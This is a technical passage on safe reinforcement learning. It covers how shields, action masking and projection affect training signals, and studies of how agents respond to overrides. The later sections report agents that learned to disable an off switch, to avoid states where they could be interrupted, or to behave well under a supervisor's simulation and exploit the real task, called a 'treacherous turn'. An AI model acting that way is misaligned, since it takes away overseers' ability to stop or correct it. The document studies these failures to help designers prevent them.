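One agent will fall about once in 5,300 steps. The other, which proposes "stay" in cell 3 and "left" in cell 4, never falls, although both earn the same reward and have the same shield.

Designers therefore have good reason to want an agent that rarely needs its enforcer, even if they never intend to switch it off. They can measure how much an agent depends on the enforcer by running it without one in a simulator and counting violations. In the row of cells, even a tiny penalty for each intervention would make the agent prefer the safer of the two policies. On the drone, the penalty's weight had to be much larger, and the largest weight reduced the agent's return with the filter on by about 5%.

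## How blocked and replaced actions change the training signal

When an enforcer overrides an action, the learning algorithm has a proposed action and an executed action but only one result. For example, the agent in the row of six cells earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 4. It is in cell 4 and proposes "right", but the shield executes "left". No wind blows, so the agent arrives in cell 3 with a reward of 0. The algorithm can credit this result to either "right" or "left".

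*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to record a step in which the enforcer blocks or replaces the agent's action. All four record the real next state and reward. They differ only in which action they credit and whether they apply a penalty c for triggering the enforcer.

| What the algorithm records | Credited action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
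| Proposed action | right | 0 |
| Proposed action with penalty | right | −c |
| Executed action | left | 0 |
| Both | right, then left | −c for right, 0 for left |

### Effects on value estimates

Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, with a wind probability of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 as before. The best safe return from cell 4 is then 1.

If the algorithm credits the proposed action, the estimate for "right" in cell 4 settles at 1, the same as for "left". This is correct because the shield gives both proposals the same effect. With a penalty of 0.1, "right" settles at 0.9 and the agent prefers "left".

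If the algorithm credits only the executed action, it never updates the estimate for "right" in cell 4, which stays at whatever number it started with. Starting at 0 does no harm, since "left" soon looks better. Starting at 2, the agent proposes "right" for ever, because no experience can correct the estimate. The error also spreads to other estimates through the maximum in the Q-learning rule, which in cells 3 and 4 is now the uncorrected 2 for "right". The estimate for moving left from cell 4 therefore settles at

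0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9,

almost twice the true value. Masking can cause the same error, since the agent never tries masked actions either. The remedy that Krasowski and colleagues describe for masked deep Q-learning is to take the maximum over the permitted actions only, which brings the estimate back to 1. With a neural network in place of the table, the remedy matters more, because nobody chooses the starting number. It is whatever the network happens to output for an action it has no data on.

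Recording both the blocked action and its replacement gives the agent two updates from one step. In their original work on shielding, Alshiekh and colleagues credited the executed action and suggested recording both to extract more information.

### Effects on policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. They compare the result of a step with the result they expected, and the difference is called the advantage. If the policy π turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, one update pushes the score of the credited action a by

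advantage × (1 − π(a)),

and the score of every other action b by −advantage × π(b).

Suppose a policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A earns 0 and B earns 1. C is forbidden, and the enforcer executes A in its place. The expected reward is 0.3, so the advantage is −0.3 whenever the enforcer executes A and 0.7 whenever it executes B. The average pushes are:

| Credited action | A | B | C |
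|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Executed | −0.21 | +0.21 | 0 |

The first row gives the correct gradient for an agent whose actions pass through this enforcer. The second row attributes the results of both A and C to A.

The distortion can be larger when actions are numbers, such as motor commands. A common policy draws its proposals from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One update for action a moves the mean by advantage × (a − μ)/σ². With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a proposal one standard deviation from the mean moves it by 2 times the advantage. If the enforcer executes 1 instead and the algorithm credits the executed action, the mean moves by 8 times the advantage, towards 1 after a good result and away from 1 after a bad one.

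When enforcement replaces an action, crediting the executed action is a problem for on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen in any way. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise crediting the executed action only when the algorithm is off-policy.

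### The gradient under masking

Masking avoids the choice between two actions, because the agent selects only permitted actions. But a programmer can make a similar mistake by drawing the action from one set of probabilities and updating another.

If the enforcer masks C, the probabilities of A and B are divided by their sum of 0.8 and become 0.625 and 0.375. Suppose the agent chooses A and the advantage is 1. The update can use the masked probabilities or the original ones:

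| Probabilities used in the update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked (0.625, 0.375, 0) | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Original (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The second update lowers the score of C, a forbidden action that the agent could not have chosen. If the advantage were −1, all the signs would flip and the score of C would rise.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with the mask is a valid policy gradient. In any state, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

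They also trained agents with the mistaken version in the strategy game where a worker gathers resources. On the smallest map, it earned 59.6 points against 40 for correct masking, because the worker learned to fetch extra resources from the far side of the map. The scores were equal on the two middle maps, and on the largest the mistaken version earned 38.5 points against 40. But its policy changed far more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for correct masking. So the mistake may go unnoticed on an easy task but slow learning on a harder one.

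### What the agent never tries

In the strategy game, as in Carr and colleagues' maze, blocking bad choices brought the first reward sooner. On every map, agents with a mask received it within 0.08% of the training time, or about 400 of 500,000 steps. Agents that could select any position, with or without a penalty for invalid ones, needed between 0.4% and 3.4% of it.

Without a mask, shared weights can also suppress valid actions before the agent ever needs them, as the previous section mentioned. A theorem in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* puts a number on this effect. Its example is a corridor with a staircase at the end, where each update in the corridor also lowers the score of "descend" at the staircase. If n is the number of actions and K the total of these pushes, the probability of "descend" when the agent first reaches the staircase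 is at most

e^(−K) / n.

With 20 actions and K = 5, it has fallen from 1 in 20 to less than 1 in 2,900.

The theorem requires that the invalid action is worse than the best valid one in every state visited so far, and that the network represents the new state much like the old ones. The proof covers policies that are linear in their features, but the paper also reports correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 between such features in deep networks. A common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its probabilities spread out. With this bonus, the theorem gives a lower limit on the action's probability, but the limit is too low to be useful at ordinary settings. For example, it is e^(−10,000) with a maximum reward of 1, a bonus weight of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99.

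Masking prevents this suppression, but a masked agent gets no training signal about which states make an action valid. In the same paper, the masked network's features for states where an action was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with its features for states where the action was invalid. Training the network to predict the mask as a side task reduced the correlation to about 0.4. This needs no extra labelling, since the enforcer already computes the mask. Agents that used the predicted mask after training scored 43.2, against 43.9 with the true one. That is a good result for a game, but a predicted mask can be wrong, so the enforcer's guarantee does not hold for agents that rely on one.

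Könighofer and colleagues suggest that blocking hurts generalisation more broadly, but this is less certain. Krasowski and colleagues share the concern but did not measure the effect. Any loss seems most likely when the forbidden actions would have taught the agent something it needs in permitted states. For example, a drone that never flies near its tilt limit has no data on how it handles when a gust pushes it close to that limit.

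### Action aliasing

Enforcers for continuous actions often use projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Suppose an action is a single number and the enforcer reduces anything above 1 to 1. Proposals of 1.5 and 3 then lead to the same executed action, next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

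Clipping harms learning when the best action is inside the permitted range. Suppose the upper limit is 1, the best action is 0.5 and the policy currently proposes 3. Clipping would also turn a proposal of 2.9 or 3.1 into 1, so the agent has no evidence that lower proposals would be better. Exploration noise might help if it is large enough. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 brings a proposal of 1.5 under the limit about once in 20 tries, but brings a proposal of 3 under it less than once in ten billion.

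If the best permitted action is 1, aliasing does not reduce reward while the enforcer is on. But no training signal moves the policy back towards the limit, so random fluctuations in training can carry its proposals further and further past it.

When actions have two or more dimensions, projection may remove only part of the information. For example, if both numbers in an action must lie between −1 and 1, projection turns (1.5, 0.2) and (3, 0.2) into (1, 0.2), so the agent can still learn about the second number but not the first. At a corner it can learn about neither, because every proposal with both numbers above 1 becomes (1, 1).

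### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Projection can fit into the learning algorithm in two ways. Most modern algorithms for continuous actions train two networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that estimates how good they are.

The designer can treat the enforcer as part of the environment, as in the filtered MDP of the previous section. The algorithm then needs no change, and the critic learns the value of proposed actions from the data. Alternatively, the designer can treat the enforcer as the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates executed actions, and the algorithm differentiates the enforcer to find how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

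Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same best achievable return. For some algorithms, training is also identical. In advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a stochastic policy and a critic that evaluates only states, not actions, both versions make the same updates if they start from the same weights.

The two versions differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, which proposes a single action in each state. Such an algorithm asks the critic in which direction the action should change and moves the policy that way. Aliasing affects this step differently in the two versions:

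- With the enforcer in the environment, a perfect critic rates 1.5 and 3 equally. Its estimates are flat beyond the limit, so they give no direction. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.
- With the enforcer in the policy, the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by the slope of the projection. The executed action stays at 1 when the proposal changes from 3 to 2.9, so the slope of the projection is 0 and so is the product. In several dimensions the slope is a matrix, the Jacobian, and it loses rank because it maps some directions to zero.

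An imperfect critic can reduce the problem in the first version, because a neural network rarely learns a perfectly flat surface and some slope may remain. In the second version, the projection itself makes the gradient zero, so the problem persists whatever the critic learns. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the enforcer is part of the policy.

### Three remedies for aliasing

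The usual remedy with the enforcer in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)².

With w = 1, the penalty is 0.25 for a proposal of 1.5 and 4 for a proposal of 3, so the agent again has a reason to lower its proposal. A constant penalty for each intervention would discourage the agent from crossing the limit, but proposals of 1.5 and 3 would still earn the same reward.

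When the enforcer is part of the policy, a reward penalty doesn't help, because the zero slope of the projection cancels its effect on the policy update. Earlier work therefore adds the squared distance between the proposed action and its projection directly to the loss that the policy update minimises. This distance loss covers only the current step, and it can push a proposal to the edge of the permitted range but not into the interior. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties resulting from a proposal. Its slope reaches the policy without passing through the projection, so it can guide proposals into the interior.

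They compared these remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives mean returns over seven training runs for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. For each remedy, it shows the result with the best of four weights between 0.1 and 2. Returns closer to zero are better.

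| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the version with the enforcer in the policy did clearly worse on three tasks, as the theory predicts, and some of its training runs never converged. With a remedy it caught up, and according to the paper's statistical tests, one of its two remedied versions was always at least as good as the reward penalty. That comparison slightly favors the remedies, because two remedies with four weights each had eight chances to do well and the reward penalty had four. The spread between runs was also wide, often more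 than a third of the mean.

Training also took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long with the enforcer in the policy, because the algorithm has to differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update. It therefore seems sensible to start by treating the enforcer as part of the environment, with no remedy.

### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five algorithm variants, ten random seeds for each, and the same safe set throughout. Their replacement method executed a permitted action chosen at random. They had to invent a version of masking for continuous actions, which shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the permitted range.

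The protected agents never violated the constraint, while the unprotected ones still did after training converged. On the quadrotor, replacement earned a higher average reward than masking or projection when the algorithms attributed the reward to the proposed action, and the enforcer intervened less often.

Aliasing probably explains why a random substitute beats the closest one. Suppose the reward equals the executed action and the permitted range is 0 to 1. Under projection, a proposal of 1.5 receives a reward of 1, the same as the best permitted action, so the reward doesn't discourage the agent from exceeding the limit. Under random replacement, the same proposal receives 0.5 on average, which acts like a penalty for exceeding the limit.

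Projection and random replacement also affect exploration differently. If the policy's mean lies exactly on the limit, projection sets half of all executed actions to the limit, so the agent sees less of the interior. Random replacement spreads those actions over the permitted range. Krasowski and colleagues also noticed that a projected action at the limit often leaves very few permitted actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent almost no choice. Small rounding errors sometimes made the projection impossible to compute.

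The results also depended on which action the algorithm recorded. Recording the proposed action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most visibly with PPO. This fits the arithmetic above, because the random action used in replacement tends to be further from the proposed action than the closest permitted action, which projection uses.

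This ranking may not hold in general, because the poor result for masking reflects a makeshift method that requires the permitted range to be a box centred on the full range. For discrete actions, Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to implement and effective, and Huang and Ontañón's results support this. The survey's other comparisons are mixed. In one driving study, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In another, the agent trained with projection reached its goal more often, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. In a study of energy systems, a fixed fallback action did better than a random substitute.

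### Whether to penalise interventions

In theory, a penalty for interventions does not lower the best return an agent can earn safely. If the agent itself proposes the actions of the best safe behaviour, the enforcer never intervenes, so the agent incurs no penalty and earns the full return. This holds for a penalty of any size, provided that the enforcer leaves safe actions alone.

A learning agent can't always propose the action it intends, however, because it adds noise to explore. Suppose again that the reward equals the executed action and the limit is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each intervention subtracts 1 from the reward. If the agent aims at 1, the noise triggers the enforcer half the time. The agent gets the most reward on average by aiming at about 0.75, where the enforcer intervenes on about one step in ten. If the designer switches off the noise after training,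 the agent still proposes 0.75 and gets a quarter less reward than it would by proposing 1.

A penalty can also stop an agent from learning the task. In the strategy game, Huang and Ontañón penalized agents for selecting invalid units. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 led to the full 40 points, a penalty of 0.1 to 30, and a penalty of 1 to none. The agents with the largest penalty selected no invalid units and gathered no resources. On the three larger maps, agents averaged at most one point with any penalty between 0 and 1, while masking led to 40 points every time. Shared weights could make this worse, because a penalty widens the gap between forbidden and permitted actions, and that gap drives the suppression of actions the agent will need later.

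The results of Markgraf and colleagues show how much depends on the task and the weight:

| Algorithm and task | Weight | Interventions per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, pendulum | none | 170 | −177 |
| | 0.5 | 0.5 | −25 |
| | 2 | 39 | −156 |
| TD3, pendulum | none | 0.01 | −12 |
| | 2 | 0 | −45 |
| TD3, building | none | 17 | −16 |
| | 1 | 0 | −23 |
| A2C, obstacles | none | 57 | −19 |
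| | 2 | 100 | −56 |

On the pendulum task, a moderate penalty corrected the behaviour of an A2C agent that had relied on the enforcer almost constantly. The TD3 agent rarely triggered the enforcer even without the penalty, so it had no such reliance to correct, and adding the penalty still lowered its return. On the building task, the penalty eliminated all interventions, but the agent earned less reward.

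On the obstacle task, penalising interventions made them more frequent. At the two largest penalty weights, every episode had exactly 100 interventions, presumably one at every step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results on this task to the difficulty of weighing safety against performance. Perhaps the penalty kept the agent from finding a way around the obstacles, so it stayed pressed against one.

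Penalties work best where staying safe also helps the agent complete the task. In the balancing tasks, the goal is the upright or level position at the centre of the safe set, so moving away from the limits also brings the agent closer to the goal. By contrast, the shortest path around an obstacle runs close to its edge, so a penalty pushes the agent off the best route. Krasowski and colleagues recommend penalising interventions whenever possible, but both of their tasks were balancing tasks, which favour penalties. They add that other environments may need more careful tuning, or that the penalty may fail there altogether.

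A designer who uses a penalty should therefore try several weights, including zero, and check both the return and the number of interventions. The TD3 agent in the building would have looked like a complete success if only interventions had been counted.

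## How an agent responds to being overridden

The agents in the previous sections could trigger their enforcers more or less often, but none could switch an enforcer off. A robot that can reach an off switch might be able to. If stops reduce the robot's reward and some action makes them less likely, a learning algorithm may well find that action.

Overrides can distort learning even when there is no switch to press. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a higher reward, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. Suppose a completed trip outside earns a reward of 1 and sorting for the same length of time earns 0.6. If half the trips end in a shutdown with no reward, a trip earns 0.5 on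 average, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the learning algorithm treats the shutdowns as part of the task.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While it lasts, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy π_INT, such as "stop moving", in place of its own policy π. Let I(s) be the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The agent takes action a with probability

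θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a designer can make any policy interruptible in this way. The difficulty is what the agent learns while it is being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even as θ rises to 1.

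That policy may not maximise the interrupted agent's reward. In one of their examples, the agent can choose b in the first state, earn 0.9 and stay there. Or it can choose a, earn 1 and move to a second state, where it could earn another 1 but may be interrupted and earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, always choosing a is worth 2 without interruptions and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, a is worth at most 1.75. A reward maximiser therefore switches to b and never enters the state where people can interrupt it, while a safely interruptible agent keeps choosing a.

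Q-learning is safely interruptible as it stands, but the closely related algorithm Sarsa is not. Sarsa replaces the maximum in the Q-learning rule with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces a low-value action, that value lowers the estimate for the previous step, and the agent learns to avoid states where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the agent took.

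"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The paper offers this result as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. The proof does show that an agent can be intelligent without resisting. But nobody can build this agent, because its policy is uncomputable, so the proof is little evidence of how the agents that people build will behave.

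### The modified-action MDP

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to overrides of almost any kind. Its modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. This probability is π(a | s) if there is no enforcer. If the enforcer is a mask, it is the masked probability, which is zero for forbidden actions.

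The function can also describe a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. The function is therefore more general than the filtered MDP, where the executed action depends only on the current state and the proposed action.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learning algorithm might get around overrides:

- It has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that lead to states where overrides restrict the agent less. The agent might hide from a supervisor or disable an off switch.
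- It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that avoid an override at the current step. The agent might propose an action that the enforcer lets through, or its policy might merely look harmless to a supervisor who inspects it.

"Adversarial" is a harsh word for some of this behaviour. An agent that proposes permitted actions because forbidden ones don't work is doing what most shield designers hope for. But the same incentive can work against the designer. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a learned action filter.

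### What four algorithms learn

Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Three keep estimates Q(s, a) and credit each result to the executed action, but differ in how they value the next state. The fourth, an evolution strategy, tries variants of a whole policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Value it gives the next state | Overrides it accounts for | Incentives |
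|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest estimate for any action | None | Neither |
| Virtual Sarsa | Estimate for an action drawn from the policy | None | Neither |
| Empirical Sarsa | Estimate for the executed action | Future ones | State |
| Evolution strategy | None | Current and future ones | State and policy |

The estimates of Q-learning settle where

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

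with R(s, a) as the expected reward. P_A does not appear in this equation. The enforcer affects how often the agent executes each action, and so how quickly each estimate improves, but not the value it approaches. The equation is the same as for an agent with no enforcer, so Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without one.

Virtual Sarsa applies the repaired version of Sarsa to overrides in general. It replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the average over the policy's own actions. Once the agent stops exploring, its policy always picks the action with the highest estimate, so the average equals the maximum and the result is the same as for Q-learning.

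Empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version, and its equation does contain the enforcer:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ P_A(a′ | π, s′) Q(s′, a′).

The agent's value estimates reflect every override from the next step onwards, but Q(s, a) is still the value of executing a now. So the agent proposes the action with the highest value even if the enforcer is certain to block it.

The evolution strategy has no separate estimates for states and actions. It compares only total rewards, and every override that changes the total counts.

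### Conditions for convergence

Langlois and Everitt prove that the three algorithms that use estimates converge under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and rewards must be bounded. The learning rates for each estimate must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must also execute every action in every state infinitely often. Both versions of Sarsa also need exploration to fade out.

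Empirical Sarsa also requires its equations to have a solution, and they may not have one if the enforcer reacts to how certain the policy is. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again. The enforcer turns action 3 into action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy is at all uncertain, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always pick it. Once it does, action 3 is worth −0.8 and the agent should stop picking it, so no policy is best given its own value estimates.

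The requirement that the agent execute every action infinitely often is the one that creates a problem for safety. A shield that blocks every forbidden action violates it by design. Orseau and Armstrong satisfy it by keeping θ below 1 during learning, so the off switch sometimes fails when pressed. In one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, the agent explores with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and θ is 1 − 1/√n.

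Suppose an agent with three actions visits a state a million times under this schedule, and the enforcer always tries to block one of the actions. That action gets through about five times if the agent tries it only at random, but about 2,000 times if the agent prefers it, as an agent that ignores overrides may well do.

That might be acceptable for a robot that gets wet, but not for a drone flying near people. If the shield never fails, these convergence proofs don't apply to Q-learning that credits executed actions, and the estimates for blocked actions keep their starting values, as the previous section described.

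### A supervisor who simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt built Simulation-Oversight, a small environment, to show the differences between the four algorithms. In each episode, the agent chooses whether to do a task in reality or in a simulation, and the environment sends it to the other one 10% of the time. The agent can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In reality, completing the task properly gives a reward of 2 and exploiting the flaw gives 3. In the simulation, the rewards are 0 and 1. Aborting gives a reward of −3.

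If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first simulates what the agent's policy would do in the simulated task. If the policy would choose "exploit" there, the supervisor makes the agent abort. The override therefore depends on how the policy would act in a state the agent isn't in.

They trained each algorithm for 10⁷ steps in each of 100 independent runs. All runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column gives the average reward per episode that follows from the rules, and the last row shows the behaviour the designer wanted.

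| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did worst by a wide margin. Because they explored on one step in ten, the supervisor's simulation produced an action other than "exploit" about 7% of the time, and the real action went ahead. They learned from these cases that exploiting the real task earns 3, and they kept trying it although the supervisor nearly always stopped them. Both had started with the intended behaviour, because of how the program broke ties, but lost it as they learned.

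Empirical Sarsa learned that entering reality usually ends in an abort, so it chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. This choice reflects the state incentive, but the agent still proposed to exploit whenever it ended up in reality.

The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaved well in the simulation, so the supervisor let it act, and it then exploited the real task. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an agent cooperates until it can gain more by not cooperating. The evolution strategy produced this behavior without planning any deception, because it kept whichever policies scored well and deceptive ones scored best.

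Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable here, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. This seems right, since a supervisor will notice an agent that earns −2.6 and aborts in nine episodes out of ten, but may overlook one that earns 2.7 and passes every check.

### Off switches and whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of small grid tasks for testing safety properties. Two of its environments show that an agent should sometimes take overrides into account.

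In Off-Switch, the agent must walk through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. At one cell in the corridor, an interruption has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. An agent that ignores the button loses 100 points in half of all episodes, so it averages less than −25. An agent that presses the button always reaches the goal. Leike and colleagues want the agent to leave the button alone, because people need to be able to stop it.

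In Whisky-Gold, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the gold and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for another 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. The agent should learn to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on both tasks, with a smaller grid for the whisky:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
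|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm got both right. The paper reports that each algorithm's final behaviour was the same in every run, but it gives the number of runs as both 10 and 15, and their length as both 10⁷ and 10⁸ steps. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is less certain than the table suggests, because that experiment used a fixed learning rate, which the convergence theorem does not allow, and individual runs switched between strategies during training.

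Leike and colleagues had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

### The price of ignoring overrides

A modified-action MDP uses the same function, P_A, to describe an interruption and a loss of motor control, because in both cases the agent executes something other than what its policy chose. An agent trained with an algorithm that ignores P_A therefore has no incentive to avoid being interrupted, but it also has no incentive to avoid damage that interferes with its actions. A robot trained this way would plan as if its motors always carried out its commands. It would have no reason to avoid a movement that wears out a joint if the only harm was that later commands failed.

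It would also prepare poorly for overrides it should expect. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should avoid starting a job at 1:55 that it can't safely leave half done. They write that this may require a completely different solution.

A designer can get the right behaviour on both grid tasks by choosing which action the algorithm records. Q-learning ignores the override if the algorithm records the executed action. Recording the proposed action instead makes the override part of how the environment responds, so Q-learning learns to take it into account. The designer of a robot could therefore record executed actions when a supervisor steps in and proposed actions when a motor fails. This works only if the override depends only on the state and the proposed action, which rules out a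 supervisor like the one in Simulation-Oversight. The designer also has to know whether an override is an intervention or a fault, and an unexpected fault may be hard to distinguish from an intervention.

### Why filtered training gives a different answer

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning can converge to a policy that takes no account of the enforcer. However, the theorem by Oh and colleagues, described earlier, shows that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can reach the best safe return, even with Q-learning. The two results are compatible because the filtered MDP is defined over the actions the agent proposes, while Langlois and Everitt's Q-learning assigns credit to the actions that are executed.

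The row of six cells shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reward in cell 4, the wind and the discount factor are the same as before, and the shield executes "left" whenever it blocks a proposal.

An agent that attributes the outcome to the action it proposed learns that proposing "right" in cell 3 only sends it left. It proposes "stay" instead and gets a return of 1, the best safe return.

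Now let the agent credit the executed action, and let the shield fail now and then on Orseau and Armstrong's schedule, so that the convergence proof applies. The agent learns that moving right from cell 3 is worth about 4.7, which is true if nothing stops it. It therefore keeps proposing "right". By the time the shield has almost stopped failing, each such proposal sends the agent left instead, and it spends most of its time shuttling between cells 2 and 3. Its return from cell 3 is about 0.47. (If the shield executed the nearest permitted action instead, the agent would stay in cell 3 and get the full return of 1 by luck.)

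If the enforcer is fixed and the agent cannot influence it, the better approach is to credit the actions the agent proposes and let the agent adapt. The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't extend to an enforcer that the agent can disable, because it assumes a perfect filter and a disabled filter is no longer perfect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. Such mechanisms remove the most alarming form of the state incentive, but they would not have helped with the warehouse robot, which avoided interruptions just by staying indoors.

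An agent's response also depends on when the enforcer is introduced. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes made before an agent's policy is chosen from those made after. They argue that the training process is usually what adapts, since a trained policy with frozen weights cannot respond to a change in what its actions do. An enforcer added after training therefore gives an agent with frozen weights no incentive to evade it, but the agent's policy isn't adapted to the enforcer either, as with the drone whose filter was added only after training. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can still learn to get around the enforcer.

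### Deep networks and policy gradients

The convergence theorems cover tabular agents, but most agents now use neural networks. In 2017, Leike and colleagues tested two deep algorithms on their gridworlds. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables the off switch, while Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning, did not. On the whisky task, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with the Sarsa update learned to walk around it. These results match the tabular theory. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that went reasonably well.

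Rainbow's indifference depended on two settings that a programmer could easily get wrong. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it updated on the executed action. They also had to turn off a standard feature called n-step returns. With n = 3, the algorithm adds up three real rewards before it uses an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a).

The second and third rewards depend on what the agent executed after the first step, including any overrides. Leike and colleagues note that with this setting, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, it should also learn to avoid interruptions. A change that a programmer makes to speed up learning can therefore undo the indifference without producing any error.

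Policy-gradient methods are harder to predict. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers can easily make them safely interruptible. A2C's behaviour can at least be explained. Its critic learns the value of each state from what actually happened afterwards, so it gives low values to states that lead to interruptions. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The enforcer in this test reverses the policy's preferences, so the agent mostly executes the action its policy ranks lowest.

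| Algorithm | Average probability of proposing 1, 0 and −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategy | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | −0.54 |

REINFORCE did worse than the algorithms that ignore the enforcer, and far worse than choosing at random, which would earn 0. It neither ignored the override nor adapted to it. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of its behaviour to later work. No real enforcer acts like this one, but the result is a reason not to assume that every algorithm falls into one of the known categories.

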